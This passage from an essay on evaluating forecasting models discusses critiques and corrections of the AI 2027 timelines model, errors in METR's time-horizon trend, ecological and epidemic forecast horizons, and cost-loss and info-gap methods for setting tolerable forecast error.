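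The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put the first of these dates between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation did not use this curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depended on a guess that AI scores would level off at about 2.0. A score of 1.5 counted as matching the best humans, so if the guess had been 1.4, the curve would never have reached that level.

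The builders answered that the write-up gave the typed-in ranges and a reason for departing from the curve. titotal had at first overlooked the table containing them, and apologised. The builders also argued that METR's estimates and human experts' scores gave them some basis for guessing the ceiling. But they conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point, and left it out of the successor model.

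The estimates for the later gaps rest mostly on judgement, and Lifland's medians for them add up to 24.5 months. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover more gaps once AIs have crossed the listed ones. A reply in the same discussion is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires.

titotal also criticised a graph on the AI 2027 website, which members of the team had shared on social media. It showed a smooth curve running up through METR's data, and the caption said that each doubling got 15% easier. The model used 10%, and it turned out that the model had not produced the curve at all. The builders apologised. They added that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AIs with it had understated their case. Even so, anyone who checked METR's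 new results against that line was not testing the timelines model.

### What the corrections added up to

The builders had advertised a bounty for criticism, and they paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson. Johnson's comments led to the largest change in the May update. The original model had in effect assumed that research does not get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Allowing for diminishing returns moved the simpler model's median 13 months later.

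Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in that model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The successor model's date was three to five years later than the original. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

How serious the original model's errors were depends on what someone wanted from it. It was inadequate for anyone who needed the date to within a year, and someone inspecting it could have established that in April 2025. But the corrections didn't change the answer for anyone who only wanted to know whether 2027 was a serious possibility, which was "yes" both before and after.

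### "Least bad"

titotal and the builders agree on many of the faults, but disagree about the standard. titotal expects a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone bases decisions on it, as is usual in physics, and recommends plans that would survive almost any course of AI development. titotal declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that precise dates would only make people overconfident.

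Lifland called his model the "least bad" one available. People who have to take a view on AI timelines will base it on something, and the AI Futures Project says the alternative to modelling is "vibes". It thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Publishing a flawed model also lets readers see where a forecast comes from and gives other modellers something to build on. The model makes predictions about the next year or two, so its users can adjust their views before the date of its main forecast.

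The dispute supports part of this defence, because readers can inspect and change a model's code but not a hunch. titotal could find the bug because the code was public. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recounts opening the code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

The builders also say that large errors are normal in such a young field. They cite Tom Davidson's earlier model, whose median moved from about 2040 to about 2030 when someone corrected a few inputs. This makes their own mistakes more forgivable, but it weakens their claim that the model is the least bad, because if ten-year corrections are ordinary, the best model in the field can still be too inaccurate for most purposes.

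Calling a model "least bad" ranks it against the alternatives, as the baseline in a usefulness threshold does. titotal is asking for a minimum standard, like Parker's P<sub>min</sub>. If the highest-ranked model falls below that minimum, its users should do without a model for that purpose. But a minimum taken from physics would probably exclude every forecast of AI timelines, including METR's straight line and the assumption that nothing much will change, so it wouldn't help someone who still had to choose among them.

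titotal seems to be on firmer ground when arguing within the builders' own standard. To be the least bad, an elaborate model has to be better than a simple one, and nobody had shown that the extra parts of this one improved its predictions. The builders' answer is that they would otherwise have adjusted a simple model by intuition, so it was more honest to write the adjustments down as equations. That is a good reason to publish the equations, but it doesn't show that they make the forecast more accurate. In December 2025 the builders added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

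### A forecaster who corrects the model

Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, whose median was December 2028, and put his own median at 2030. The May corrections then moved the model's median to March 2030, so his allowance was roughly right even though he hadn't known what the errors were.

He did the same with the successor model, moving its median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for a possible shortage of training data. The AI Futures Project reports that in 2026 he was still adding time for unknown mistakes, but less than in 2025 because people had tested the new model more thoroughly.

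A model that needs this treatment may no longer contribute to the forecast. The personal forecast can be written as F = M + c, where M is the model's date and c is the correction. If Lifland bases c on how far such models usually miss and then keeps it fixed, any change in the inputs that shifts M also shifts F, so the model still informs the forecast. But if he starts from the date that feels right, c is just that date minus M, and the model has no effect on the forecast.

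A single forecast cannot show which of these happened, but a series can, because F should move when M moves. There is some evidence that it did. Lifland's own dates got later as the models' dates did, and Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that his intuition still favoured earlier dates but that he had mostly followed the successor model.

The correction has almost no track record. An engineer's safety margin is based on many past failures, whereas Lifland's first correction has looked right once, in a case that is not yet over. The correction is also large, since a shift of one to two years is about as big as the effect of choosing one growth curve over the other, the most disputed choice in the model. So M + c may be a sensible forecast for the next decade, but it gives little reason to prefer 2029 to 2031. If forecasters publish c and the reason for it along with M, others can later grade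 M and c separately.

### How much an inspection can settle

An inspector can check whether a model's dates follow from its stated assumptions. The speedup bug was an error regardless of one's views on AI, and both sides accepted this within months. An inspector can also show that a model is too imprecise for a given use. If the evidence allows any α from 5% to 20%, the date for Lifland's horizon is uncertain by 29 months even if every other input is fixed. A user who needs that date to within six months can reject the model immediately. Agreement with past data also gave no reason to trust this model over a much slower one, as titotal's pair of curves shows.

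None of this shows that AI 2027's predicted date is wrong. A superhuman coder could have arrived in 2027 even though the formula that favoured that year contained a bug, and the corrected model still gave that outcome a 30% chance.

A model that passes inspection may still contain errors. titotal and Johnson prompted different corrections, and long after titotal had examined the published graph, the builders found another bug in the code that drew it. Inspection can make undiscovered errors less likely, but it cannot be used to measure the size of those that remain.

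Most of the corrections to the AI 2027 model made its dates later. Perhaps the original leaned towards early dates. Or perhaps people who thought the dates were too early searched harder for mistakes, and errors that make the dates too late remain. An inspector who thinks the dates are too late could help to find out which explanation is right.

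## How errors grow with time and when a forecast stops beating a simple one

Comparing a model's forecasts with what happened is the only way to measure the errors that an inspection missed. These errors usually depend on how far ahead the model forecasts. A model may be useful for forecasting a month ahead but worthless a year ahead, so a usefulness threshold needs to limit the forecast's time horizon as well as its error.

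### The forecast horizon

Weather forecasters normally stop at a certain number of days ahead, because later forecasts would not be good enough to use. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, proposed that ecologists work out similar limits. Their *forecast horizon* is the time at which a forecast's average accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. (METR's time horizon is something else, a length of task.)

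For some systems there is a formula. Suppose an ecologist miscounts a population by a small amount δ and then predicts its future size with a perfect model. If the population is chaotic, the error after time t is about δ × e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ, the largest that the user can accept. Setting δ × e<sup>λT</sup> equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

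T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

If the initial count is off by 1%, the user can accept an error of up to 20%, and the error grows at a rate λ of 0.1 per day, then the forecast horizon T is 10 × ln 20, or about 30 days. Making the count ten times as accurate would extend T only to 53 days, while halving λ would double it to 60. If λ is negative, the error shrinks over time and T is infinite.

The formula covers only errors in the starting point. Petchey and colleagues also simulated a chaotic population in which the forecaster had the growth rate slightly wrong, or chance affected births and deaths. The correlation between forecast and truth started near 1 and fell almost to zero within 30 generations. Random births and deaths made the forecast horizon very short no matter how well the forecaster knew everything else.

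One of Petchey and colleagues' case studies used real data from Baltic Sea plankton that researchers had kept in a laboratory for about eight years and sampled 690 times. A neural network predicted the numbers of each kind of organism well in the short term, accounting for 70–90% of the variation, but the researchers concluded that prediction was possible only 15 to 30 days ahead. Petchey and colleagues set the threshold at 60% and calculated when the forecasts for each of ten groups of organisms fell below it. The forecast horizons were short for all the small organisms and varied widely for the larger ones.

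### Where the threshold comes from

Petchey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 60% threshold arbitrarily. That is acceptable when researchers only want to compare organisms, since they can apply the same threshold to each. The average performance of a simple statistical model can also serve as the threshold. For forecasts that people will act on, Petchey and colleagues recommend that users specify the threshold, and the variables that matter to them, in discussions before anyone runs the model. Users can base the threshold on how much harm errors would do them.

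A threshold based on a simple model and one based on users' needs can give very different horizons. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) formally defines both. The *actual* horizon is the time at which a model's error exceeds what the user tolerates, and the *relative* horizon is the time at which the model stops being more accurate than a reference model. The paper adds a *potential* horizon, estimated by assuming the model is perfect and varying only its starting conditions, which gives an upper limit on how far ahead the model could predict.

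They tried this on a machine-learning model of soil temperature at 13 French weather stations. The tolerance was 1.5°C, and the reference was an established physical model that, unlike the new one, had not started from the latest measurements. Near the surface, the new model typically stayed within the tolerance for only 6 hours but beat the reference for 12, so for the last 6 of those hours both models missed the tolerance. At 5–20 cm down, it stayed within the tolerance for the whole two-week test but beat the reference for less than two days. After that, its forecasts were still accurate enough to use but no better than the reference's. The test had a single starting date, so the exact times matter less than the finding that either limit can come first.

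Their forest example shows how much the user's tolerance matters. Foresters grade stands of trees into yield classes, and Wesselkamp and colleagues counted a forecast of tree height as a failure once it put a stand in a neighbouring class. By that rule, forecasts for Norway spruce lasted 35 years on average and those for Douglas fir failed immediately. With a tolerance of two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species would have lasted to the end of the simulation. (Part of the "observed" growth came from standard tables, so they present this as a demonstration and not as a verdict on the forest model.)

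The version published in 2025 calls the horizon a "forecast limit". In *Predictability or pondering prediction*, a plain-language account of the study, Wesselkamp points out that weather forecasts often fail because of errors in the starting conditions, while the soil forecasts seem to fail mainly because of errors in the weather data that drive them. A model of AI development that takes future growth in computing power as an input can go wrong in the same way, even if its equations and starting values are right.

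### Skill and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Forecasters call accuracy relative to a baseline *skill*. A common formula is

skill = 1 − (model's average error / baseline's average error).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and negative for one less accurate than the baseline.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub publicly tested many models this way. From 2020 it collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to four weeks ahead, and combined them into one "ensemble" forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published. The baseline predicted that weekly figures for the next month would equal last week's, with a wide range of uncertainty. The Hub scored the ensemble and the baseline by a generalised form of average error that also penalises ranges for being too wide or for missing the outcome.

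*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) compared 9.7 million case forecasts with a baseline whose central forecast was always "no change". Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for individual states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The baseline outscored most teams even when cases were rising or falling, because its ranges were wider and the teams were overconfident.

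The ensemble did better than most teams. According to the Hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), it beat the baseline on average at every distance for cases, admissions and deaths. But for cases three and four weeks ahead, the ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than 80% of the time overall. During the big waves, when people most needed a forecast, they did so less than half the time for weeks on end. In some of those weeks the ensemble was also less accurate than the baseline.

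In September 2021 the Hub therefore stopped including longer-range forecasts of cases and hospital admissions in its official ensemble. It shortened case forecasts from four weeks to two on 6 September, and to one by 27 September. It limited admissions forecasts to 14 days and did not change death forecasts. It kept producing the withdrawn forecasts for research but left them out of its regular publications.

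Reich and colleagues admit that they set no criterion beforehand. They later settled on an informal rule that a publishable forecast should never have more than three weeks in a row in which its 95% ranges contain fewer than half of the outcomes. Nearly all of the forecasts they withdrew broke this rule, but that is weak support for the decision because they wrote the rule after seeing the results. The rule seems sensible, and they could now apply it to new forecasts as a real test. They also said they might restore the longer forecasts if these performed well through both the rise and the fall of another wave.

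The CDC kept posting one-week case forecasts for three more months, then stopped those too in December 2021. In the last set, posted as the Omicron variant spread, reported cases in most places fell outside the 95% range.

Forecasts of deaths, by contrast, increased their advantage over the baseline from 33% at one week to 47% at four, because the assumption of no change lost accuracy faster than the ensemble did. Lopez and colleagues suggest that these forecasts did better partly because reported cases gave the modellers an early signal of deaths, while they had no comparable signal for cases.

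Reich and colleagues describe forecasts that look accurate for many months and then fail for a sustained period, and anyone judging models of AI development by their record should expect the same problem. The team with the best record of forecasting COVID-19 cases stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how accurate its forecasts would have been during that wave. Similarly, a model that has correctly extended a smooth AI trend for two years has not been tested on a change of pace.

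The baseline also has to suit the quantity. A forecast of no change is hard to beat for an epidemic but easy to beat for METR's time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, that forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year, and almost any model that includes growth will beat it. The appropriate baseline for the time horizon is that the trend continues.

### From a measurement error to a date

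If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

D × log₂(target / current),

where D is the doubling time. The logarithm makes the date insensitive to errors in measuring the current value, just as a more accurate count did little for the ecologist's forecast. The 3.3 doublings that a tenfold error adds take 23 months if D is seven months, but only 13 if D is four.

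When METR published the trend in March 2025, it argued from this that the forecast was fairly robust. Whether a delay of about two years is small depends on who is using the forecast. The delay would not have mattered to the graduate choosing between a job and a doctorate, but it would have ruined the legislature's plan, which needed the date to fall within a specific twelve-month period.

If the measured capability doubles every D months, someone who can tolerate an error of m months in the forecast date can tolerate a measurement error of a factor of 2<sup>m/D</sup>. This factor is larger when AI improves faster. For an error of 12 months, it is about 3.3 if D is seven and 8 if D is four.

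Actual measurement errors seem to be smaller than this. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two either way. METR also had to estimate many of the task lengths, and about a fifth of those estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's main method gave a time horizon of 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks and correcting for noise in the lengths reduced this to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns that the correction is very uncertain. The reduction would delay a forecast by 8 months if D is seven months and by 5 months if D is four, so a user who can tolerate an error of 12 months could ignore it.

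METR's argument works only if the error is about the same for every AI. If old AIs look too good and new ones not good enough, the trend line has the wrong slope, and so D is wrong too. Something like this happened in January 2026, when METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. No estimate changed by more than a factor of 2.4, but the changes made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

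| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old values for the oldest AIs instead of retesting them. The rows differ more from each other than the columns do, so the choice of where the trend starts matters more than the change of tasks.

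Going from a time horizon of 5 hours, roughly METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, to one working month, or 167 hours, takes 5.1 doublings. That is 35 months if the doubling time is seven months and 20 months if it is four. Counting from the AI's release in November 2025, the time horizon would reach one working month in October 2028 or July 2027. In March 2025, METR was fairly confident only that there would be between one and four doublings a year, which would make the wait anywhere from 15 months to five years.

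A November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, is more reassuring about the doubling time, D. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, including their failed attempts. Individual time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but D moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in D moves the date above by two to four months. METR's January revision changed the doubling time since 2023 by about twice as much, presumably because it changed the tasks. ErnestScribbler also names a possible bias that the available data could not test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which would distort the slope of the trend.

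A forecast date can also depend too little on the measurements. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, defines the horizon by where an AI's success rate matches people's, instead of by a fixed success rate. If people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as its records suggest, the figure in the title would fall to 36 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026. With a constant doubling time of seven months, a change that large in the horizon would move a date by nearly 20 years. The estimated date presumably moves so little because a horizon defined this way becomes infinite at human level, so the curve rises steeply just before it. titotal objected to the same property in the AI 2027 model. When such different measurements give nearly the same date, they are not much evidence for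 it.

### Errors that grow

A uniform measurement error delays the date by a fixed amount, while an error in D compounds over time. The uniform error may not matter at all to the testing agency in the earlier example, because the agency compares METR's future figures with its present ones, and both contain the same error.

Suppose the agency plans by the baseline, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, and it really doubles every four. After t months, the true value exceeds the forecast by a factor of

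2<sup>t × (1/4 − 1/7)</sup>,

which doubles every 9.3 months. The agency tolerates a factor of two, so its forecast horizon is 9.3 months. It needs 12, because it builds its tasks a year ahead. If the forecast also starts out 1.4 times too low because of a chance error in the latest measurement, the horizon drops to 4.8 months. The ecologists' formula gives the same answer if δ is 1.4, Δ is 2 and λ is the growth rate of the discrepancy, 0.074 per month.

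The baseline lasts the full 12 months only if the true doubling time is at least 4.4 months. METR's revised figure for 2023 onwards is 131 days, or 4.3 months. At that rate, the agency could use a seven-month doubling time to plan about 11 months ahead, but should not use it to plan a full year ahead.

D may also change during the forecast. Zvi quotes METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study used a composite of many benchmarks, so its result doesn't translate directly into time horizons. If it did, and D was four months before the speedup, the 20-month wait for month-long tasks would fall to 10 months, with a range of 7 to 16.

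Models with accelerating growth are meant to capture such changes, but they take a long time to show any skill. The superexponential curve from AI 2027, for example, starts with a doubling every 4.5 months. After a year, it differs by only about 20% from a forecast that keeps that starting rate, and the gap reaches a factor of two after 19 months. The measurement of a single AI is uncertain by about a factor of two, so a year of results could hardly show which curve was better. Measuring several AIs helps, but it does not remove errors that come from testing them all on the same tasks.

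So even if a model like this is right, its first-year results cannot show that it beats the baseline. Anyone who needs a forecast for that year loses little by using the baseline instead. The choice between the two matters to people planning three or four years ahead, who have to make it before the results can help them.

### Doubt about the target

All these calculations take the target as known. But Jurkovic's target for a superhuman coder is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000, a difference of 6.3 doublings. The table compares this disagreement with measurement errors.

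| What is wrong or in doubt | Shift in the date if D is 7 months | Shift if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every time horizon is 2.25 times too long, as METR's corrections for Opus 4.6 suggest | 8 months | 5 months |
| Every time horizon is 10 times too long | 23 months | 13 months |
| The target is 250 hours or 20,000 hours | 44 months | 25 months |

Changing the doubling time, D, from seven months to four brought the date for month-long tasks forward by 15 months. Two people working on the same model therefore disagreed about the target by enough to outweigh both this uncertainty and a tenfold measurement error. More accurate tests of today's AIs would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how capable an AI would need to be.

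The kind of task also adds uncertainty. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work, not just tidy software problems, to range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, or 70 months if the doubling time D is seven months. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, AIs kept improving at work that a computer can check but were weaker at work that takes judgement, and did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

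If messy work lags behind tidy work by a constant factor, a forecaster can correct for it by adding a fixed delay to the predicted date. Naam argues that the lag is growing. In data on how OpenAI's staff use AI, the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the METR chart imply. If that continues, the error will compound like an error in D, and no fixed delay will correct it. However, the data cover only five months at one company, and staff may give AIs different work as the AIs improve.

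Petchey and colleagues also calculated forecast horizons in space. They used the mix of birds at one place in North America to predict the mix at another, and the correlation fell below their threshold of 0.7 when the places were just over 600 km apart. A similar limit for AI would be how far a task can differ from METR's software problems before the time horizon stops predicting whether an AI can do it. Evaluators could estimate this limit by scoring AIs on steadily messier tasks. An official planning for AI in hospitals or courts would probably need it more than a better estimate of D.

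## Working out the tolerable error from the decision at stake

The users in the earlier examples had already chosen their tolerances, a factor of two for the testing agency and 1.5°C for the soil researchers. It is less arbitrary to work out the tolerance from the decision that the forecast will inform. *What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) draws on nearly twenty years of building models for companies to argue that any fixed standard will be too high for some decisions and too low for others. Some modellers keep perfecting a model when a rough version would have led to the same choice, while others trust a rough version when the choice depends on the details. Weil offered no formula for telling these situations apart, but meteorologists have one for simple decisions.

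### The cost-loss model

Suppose someone faces an event that may or may not happen, such as ice on a road. Taking precautions costs C, whether or not the event happens. If it happens and they have taken none, they lose L. Meteorologists have used this model since the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, used it to calculate what European weather forecasts were worth to different users. It needs four numbers:

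- the **base rate** o, the share of all occasions on which the event happens
- the **hit rate** H, the share of events that the forecast warned about
- the **false alarm rate** F, the share of uneventful occasions on which the forecast gave a warning anyway
- the **cost-loss ratio** α = C/L.

In this example, the testing agency has to decide, before each new AI comes out, whether to build harder test tasks. If an AI outgrows the existing tasks and the agency has nothing harder ready, it loses $1 million. One AI in five outgrows the tasks, so o = 0.2. The agency can use a model with H = 0.6 and F = 0.4. Out of 100 AIs, 20 will outgrow the tasks. The model will warn about 12 of these and miss 8, and it will give 32 false alarms about the other 80. The table shows the agency's total costs at three prices for building the harder tasks.

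| What the agency does | C = $300,000 (α = 0.30) | C = $250,000 (α = 0.25) | C = $200,000 (α = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Always prepares | $30 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| Prepares when the model warns | $21.2 million | $19 million | $16.8 million |
| Prepares only when necessary (perfect forecast) | $6 million | $5 million | $4 million |

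At $300,000, the agency would do better to ignore the model and never prepare. At $250,000 the same model saves it $1 million.

Richardson defines the value V of a forecast as the saving it brings, divided by the saving that a perfect forecast would bring. Both savings are relative to the cheaper of always and never preparing. In terms of the four numbers,

V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − αo].

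When α is greater than o, never preparing is cheaper than always preparing. Then min(α, o) equals o, which cancels the last term of the numerator, so V is positive only if

Ho(1 − α) > Fα(1 − o).

The left side is what the user saves through correct warnings, and the right side is what false alarms waste. Rearranging gives the minimum quality that the forecast must have:

H/F > [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − o)/o].

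The agency's model has an H/F of 1.5. If α is 0.30, the agency needs an H/F above 1.71, so the model is worthless to it. If α is 0.25, it needs only 1.33, which the model exceeds. The agency can also use the formula to set a limit on error. If α is 0.30 and the hit rate stays at 0.6, the false alarm rate must be below 0.35, which means fewer than 28 false alarms per 100 AIs.

When α is less than o, always preparing is cheaper than never preparing, so the model is useful only for identifying when the agency can safely skip the preparation. Missed events are then the main danger. By the same algebra, this model is worth using only if α is between about 0.14 and 0.27. If preparing cost $100,000, the agency should ignore the model and prepare every time.

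Richardson found a similar pattern in real forecasts, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no value. A yes-or-no forecast like this is most valuable to users whose α equals o, for whom V = H − F. The few real cost-loss ratios Richardson could find were low, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads.

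### When the model gives a probability

Models of AI development usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no warnings. If an event has probability p and would cause an unprepared user a loss L, the expected loss from not preparing is pL. Preparing costs C, so the user should prepare when p is greater than C/L. In Richardson's rain example, probabilities were worth more than the yes-or-no forecast to every user, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

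The tolerable error is then the distance between p and the user's α. For example, the corrections to the AI 2027 model cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Someone with an α of 0.1 should have prepared under both estimates, and someone with an α of 0.7 should not have prepared under either. The corrections changed the decision only for people whose α was between 0.30 and 0.55.

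Real users have to adjust α in two ways. If precautions prevent only part of the loss, the user should divide the cost of the precautions by that part instead of by all of L, so α doubles if they prevent only half the loss. And people who fear one very large loss more than many small costs will want to act at a lower probability than C/L. Richardson thinks most users are like this.

### Better forecasts that are worth no more

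In 1990 Richard Katz and Allan Murphy studied users who face such a choice repeatedly, as fruit growers do when there is a risk of frost. They proved that a forecast has no value until its quality passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the value rises with quality, and it rises faster as the forecast approaches perfection.

Below the threshold, the user would make the same choices without the forecast. For the agency with an α of 0.30, raising H/F from 1 to 1.7 has no value, but raising it further to 2 does. So modellers can remove a lot of error from a model of AI development without making it any more useful to a particular user. Whoever pays for the improvement should first check that it could change a decision.

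Accuracy and value can move in opposite directions. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, credit Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer (1987) with explaining why. Accuracy has several aspects, such as catching events and avoiding false alarms, and no single score captures them all. A forecaster can raise the hit rate just by warning more often, but the extra false alarms harm any user for whom they are expensive. Doswell and Brooks also imagine a weather service that is always wrong, which would score terribly on accuracy. A sensible user could still do very well by preparing for the opposite of each forecast.

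The testing agency is a less contrived example. The model is right about 60 of the 100 AIs, with 12 correct warnings and 48 correct decisions not to warn. A model that never warns would be right about 80, but it would be worth nothing, whereas the first model saves an agency with an α of 0.20 more than $3 million.

Standard skill scores can disagree widely. In an example from Richardson, forecasts of heavy rain scored 0.65 on one common measure and 0.06 on another, the Brier skill score. The Brier skill score equals the average value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Heavy rain is rare, so forecasts of it mainly help users with low ratios, and an even spread contains few of those. Anyone judging a model of AI development by a single score therefore has to ask which users that score represents.

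### False alarms and trust

A user with a low cost-loss ratio should act on small probabilities, so most of their precautions will prove unnecessary. Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's cry costs $60 if six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10, and ignoring a real wolf costs $600 if it kills three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his cries could then be false. But the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

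Roulston and Smith then let people's response depend on how cautious the forecaster is. In their simplest version, the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing one. If the forecaster warns at 10%, one person in ten acts. When precautions cost little compared with the loss, and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks much too high by the ordinary cost-loss rule but makes sense if false alarms cause people to stop listening.

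This is an illustration, not a measurement. Roulston and Smith chose the formula for people's response because it was simple, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also found that a higher threshold helps little when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which a forecaster can almost never give.

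Users may also fail to learn how good a forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) replaces the perfectly informed user of the cost-loss model with one who learns by trial and error. Such users gain less from a forecast than the standard formula implies, and the shortfall is greatest when the forecast's skill and the user's cost-loss ratio are both moderate.

People who publish AI forecasts can lose their audience through false alarms, like the boy who cried wolf. If the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 30%, anyone with an α of 0.1 should prepare, but there is a 70% chance that the preparation will look premature. If a group urges the whole public to prepare at 30%, fewer people may listen when it later has reason to announce 80%. The group can avoid part of this problem by publishing the probability and letting each user decide whether to act, because a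 30% forecast isn't a false alarm if the event doesn't happen. This works only if the audience remembers that the forecast was 30%.

### How wrong a model can be before the plan fails

The cost-loss model needs either past frequencies or a probability that the user trusts. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim describes an approach that needs neither. He asks how wrong a model can be before an acceptable outcome is no longer guaranteed. He calls this approach *info-gap theory*, after the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to make a responsible decision.

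To use it, a planner takes the model's estimate w₀ of some quantity w, states what outcome the plan must achieve, and considers wider and wider ranges around the estimate. The *robustness* of the plan is the half-width of the widest range in which the plan cannot fail:

ĥ = max{h : the plan succeeds for every w with |w − w₀| ≤ h}.

The opening example in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) is a beam that must carry an uncertain load. The beam's robustness is how large the error in the load estimate can be while the beam is still certain not to break.

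The same calculation applies to the legislature, whose rules on outside testing would be in force and up to date from month 18 to month 30. The model's forecast for the Automated Coder was month 21, so the plan still works if it arrives up to 3 months earlier or 9 months later than that. The plan's robustness is the smaller of these two errors, 3 months.

If the legislators settled for a simpler bill that would not go out of date and could pass in 12 months, the robustness would rise to 9 months. If they chose a more ambitious bill that took the full 21 months, the robustness would be zero, and any error in the wrong direction would ruin the plan. Ben-Haim regards this trade-off as general. Aiming for a better outcome leaves less room for error, and a plan that works only if the best predicted result occurs has no margin. The graduate choosing between a job and a doctorate had a robustness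 of 39 months, since she only needed the milestone to come before month 60.

In *Managing innovation dilemmas*, a reader asked Ben-Haim why anyone would leave out probabilities when experts can estimate them. Ben-Haim answered that people should use probabilities they know, but that nobody can know the probability of inventions that do not exist yet. This applies to AI more than to most subjects, because its progress depends on research nobody has done. He also argues that the most robust plan is often, though not always, the one most likely to succeed.

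### The objection that the search starts from a guess

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), he argues that Ben-Haim's robustness is a new name for the *radius of stability*, which engineers and mathematicians had long used to measure the distance from a system's normal state to the nearest point at which it breaks down. He accepts its use for small disturbances around a value that people know well, but objects that Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, where the starting estimate may be a wild guess and there is no reason to think the truth is close to it. The search stops at the first failure it meets, so it gives no information about values farther from the estimate.

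The legislature's choice shows how this can mislead. Suppose an alternative to the original bill would take 20 months to pass but never go out of date. The original has a robustness of 3 months and the alternative only 1, so the original ranks higher under info-gap theory. But the model's date could be anywhere from month 13 to month 44, depending on the value of today's coding uplift. The original bill works in 12 of those 31 months and the alternative in 24. A legislator who looked at the whole range would probably choose the alternative.

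Ben-Haim replied to an earlier version of the objection in 2012. He wrote that every method of this kind has to start from the models people have, and that his question is the right one when nobody knows the maximum error. People can be confident over a wide range around the estimate if the robustness is large, but only close to the estimate if it is small, and the analysis shows them which is the case. In the legislature's case, he could say that 1 month and 3 months are both so small that neither bill deserves much confidence.

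That is a reasonable defence of the number, but it doesn't justify using the number to rank the two bills. It also leaves "large" undefined, which Ben-Haim says is for the analyst to judge. In a paper quoted on a page of Sniedovich's website, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Keith Hayes and colleagues want anyone using the method to explain why it should give useful answers in their particular case, not just assert that it copes with severe uncertainty.

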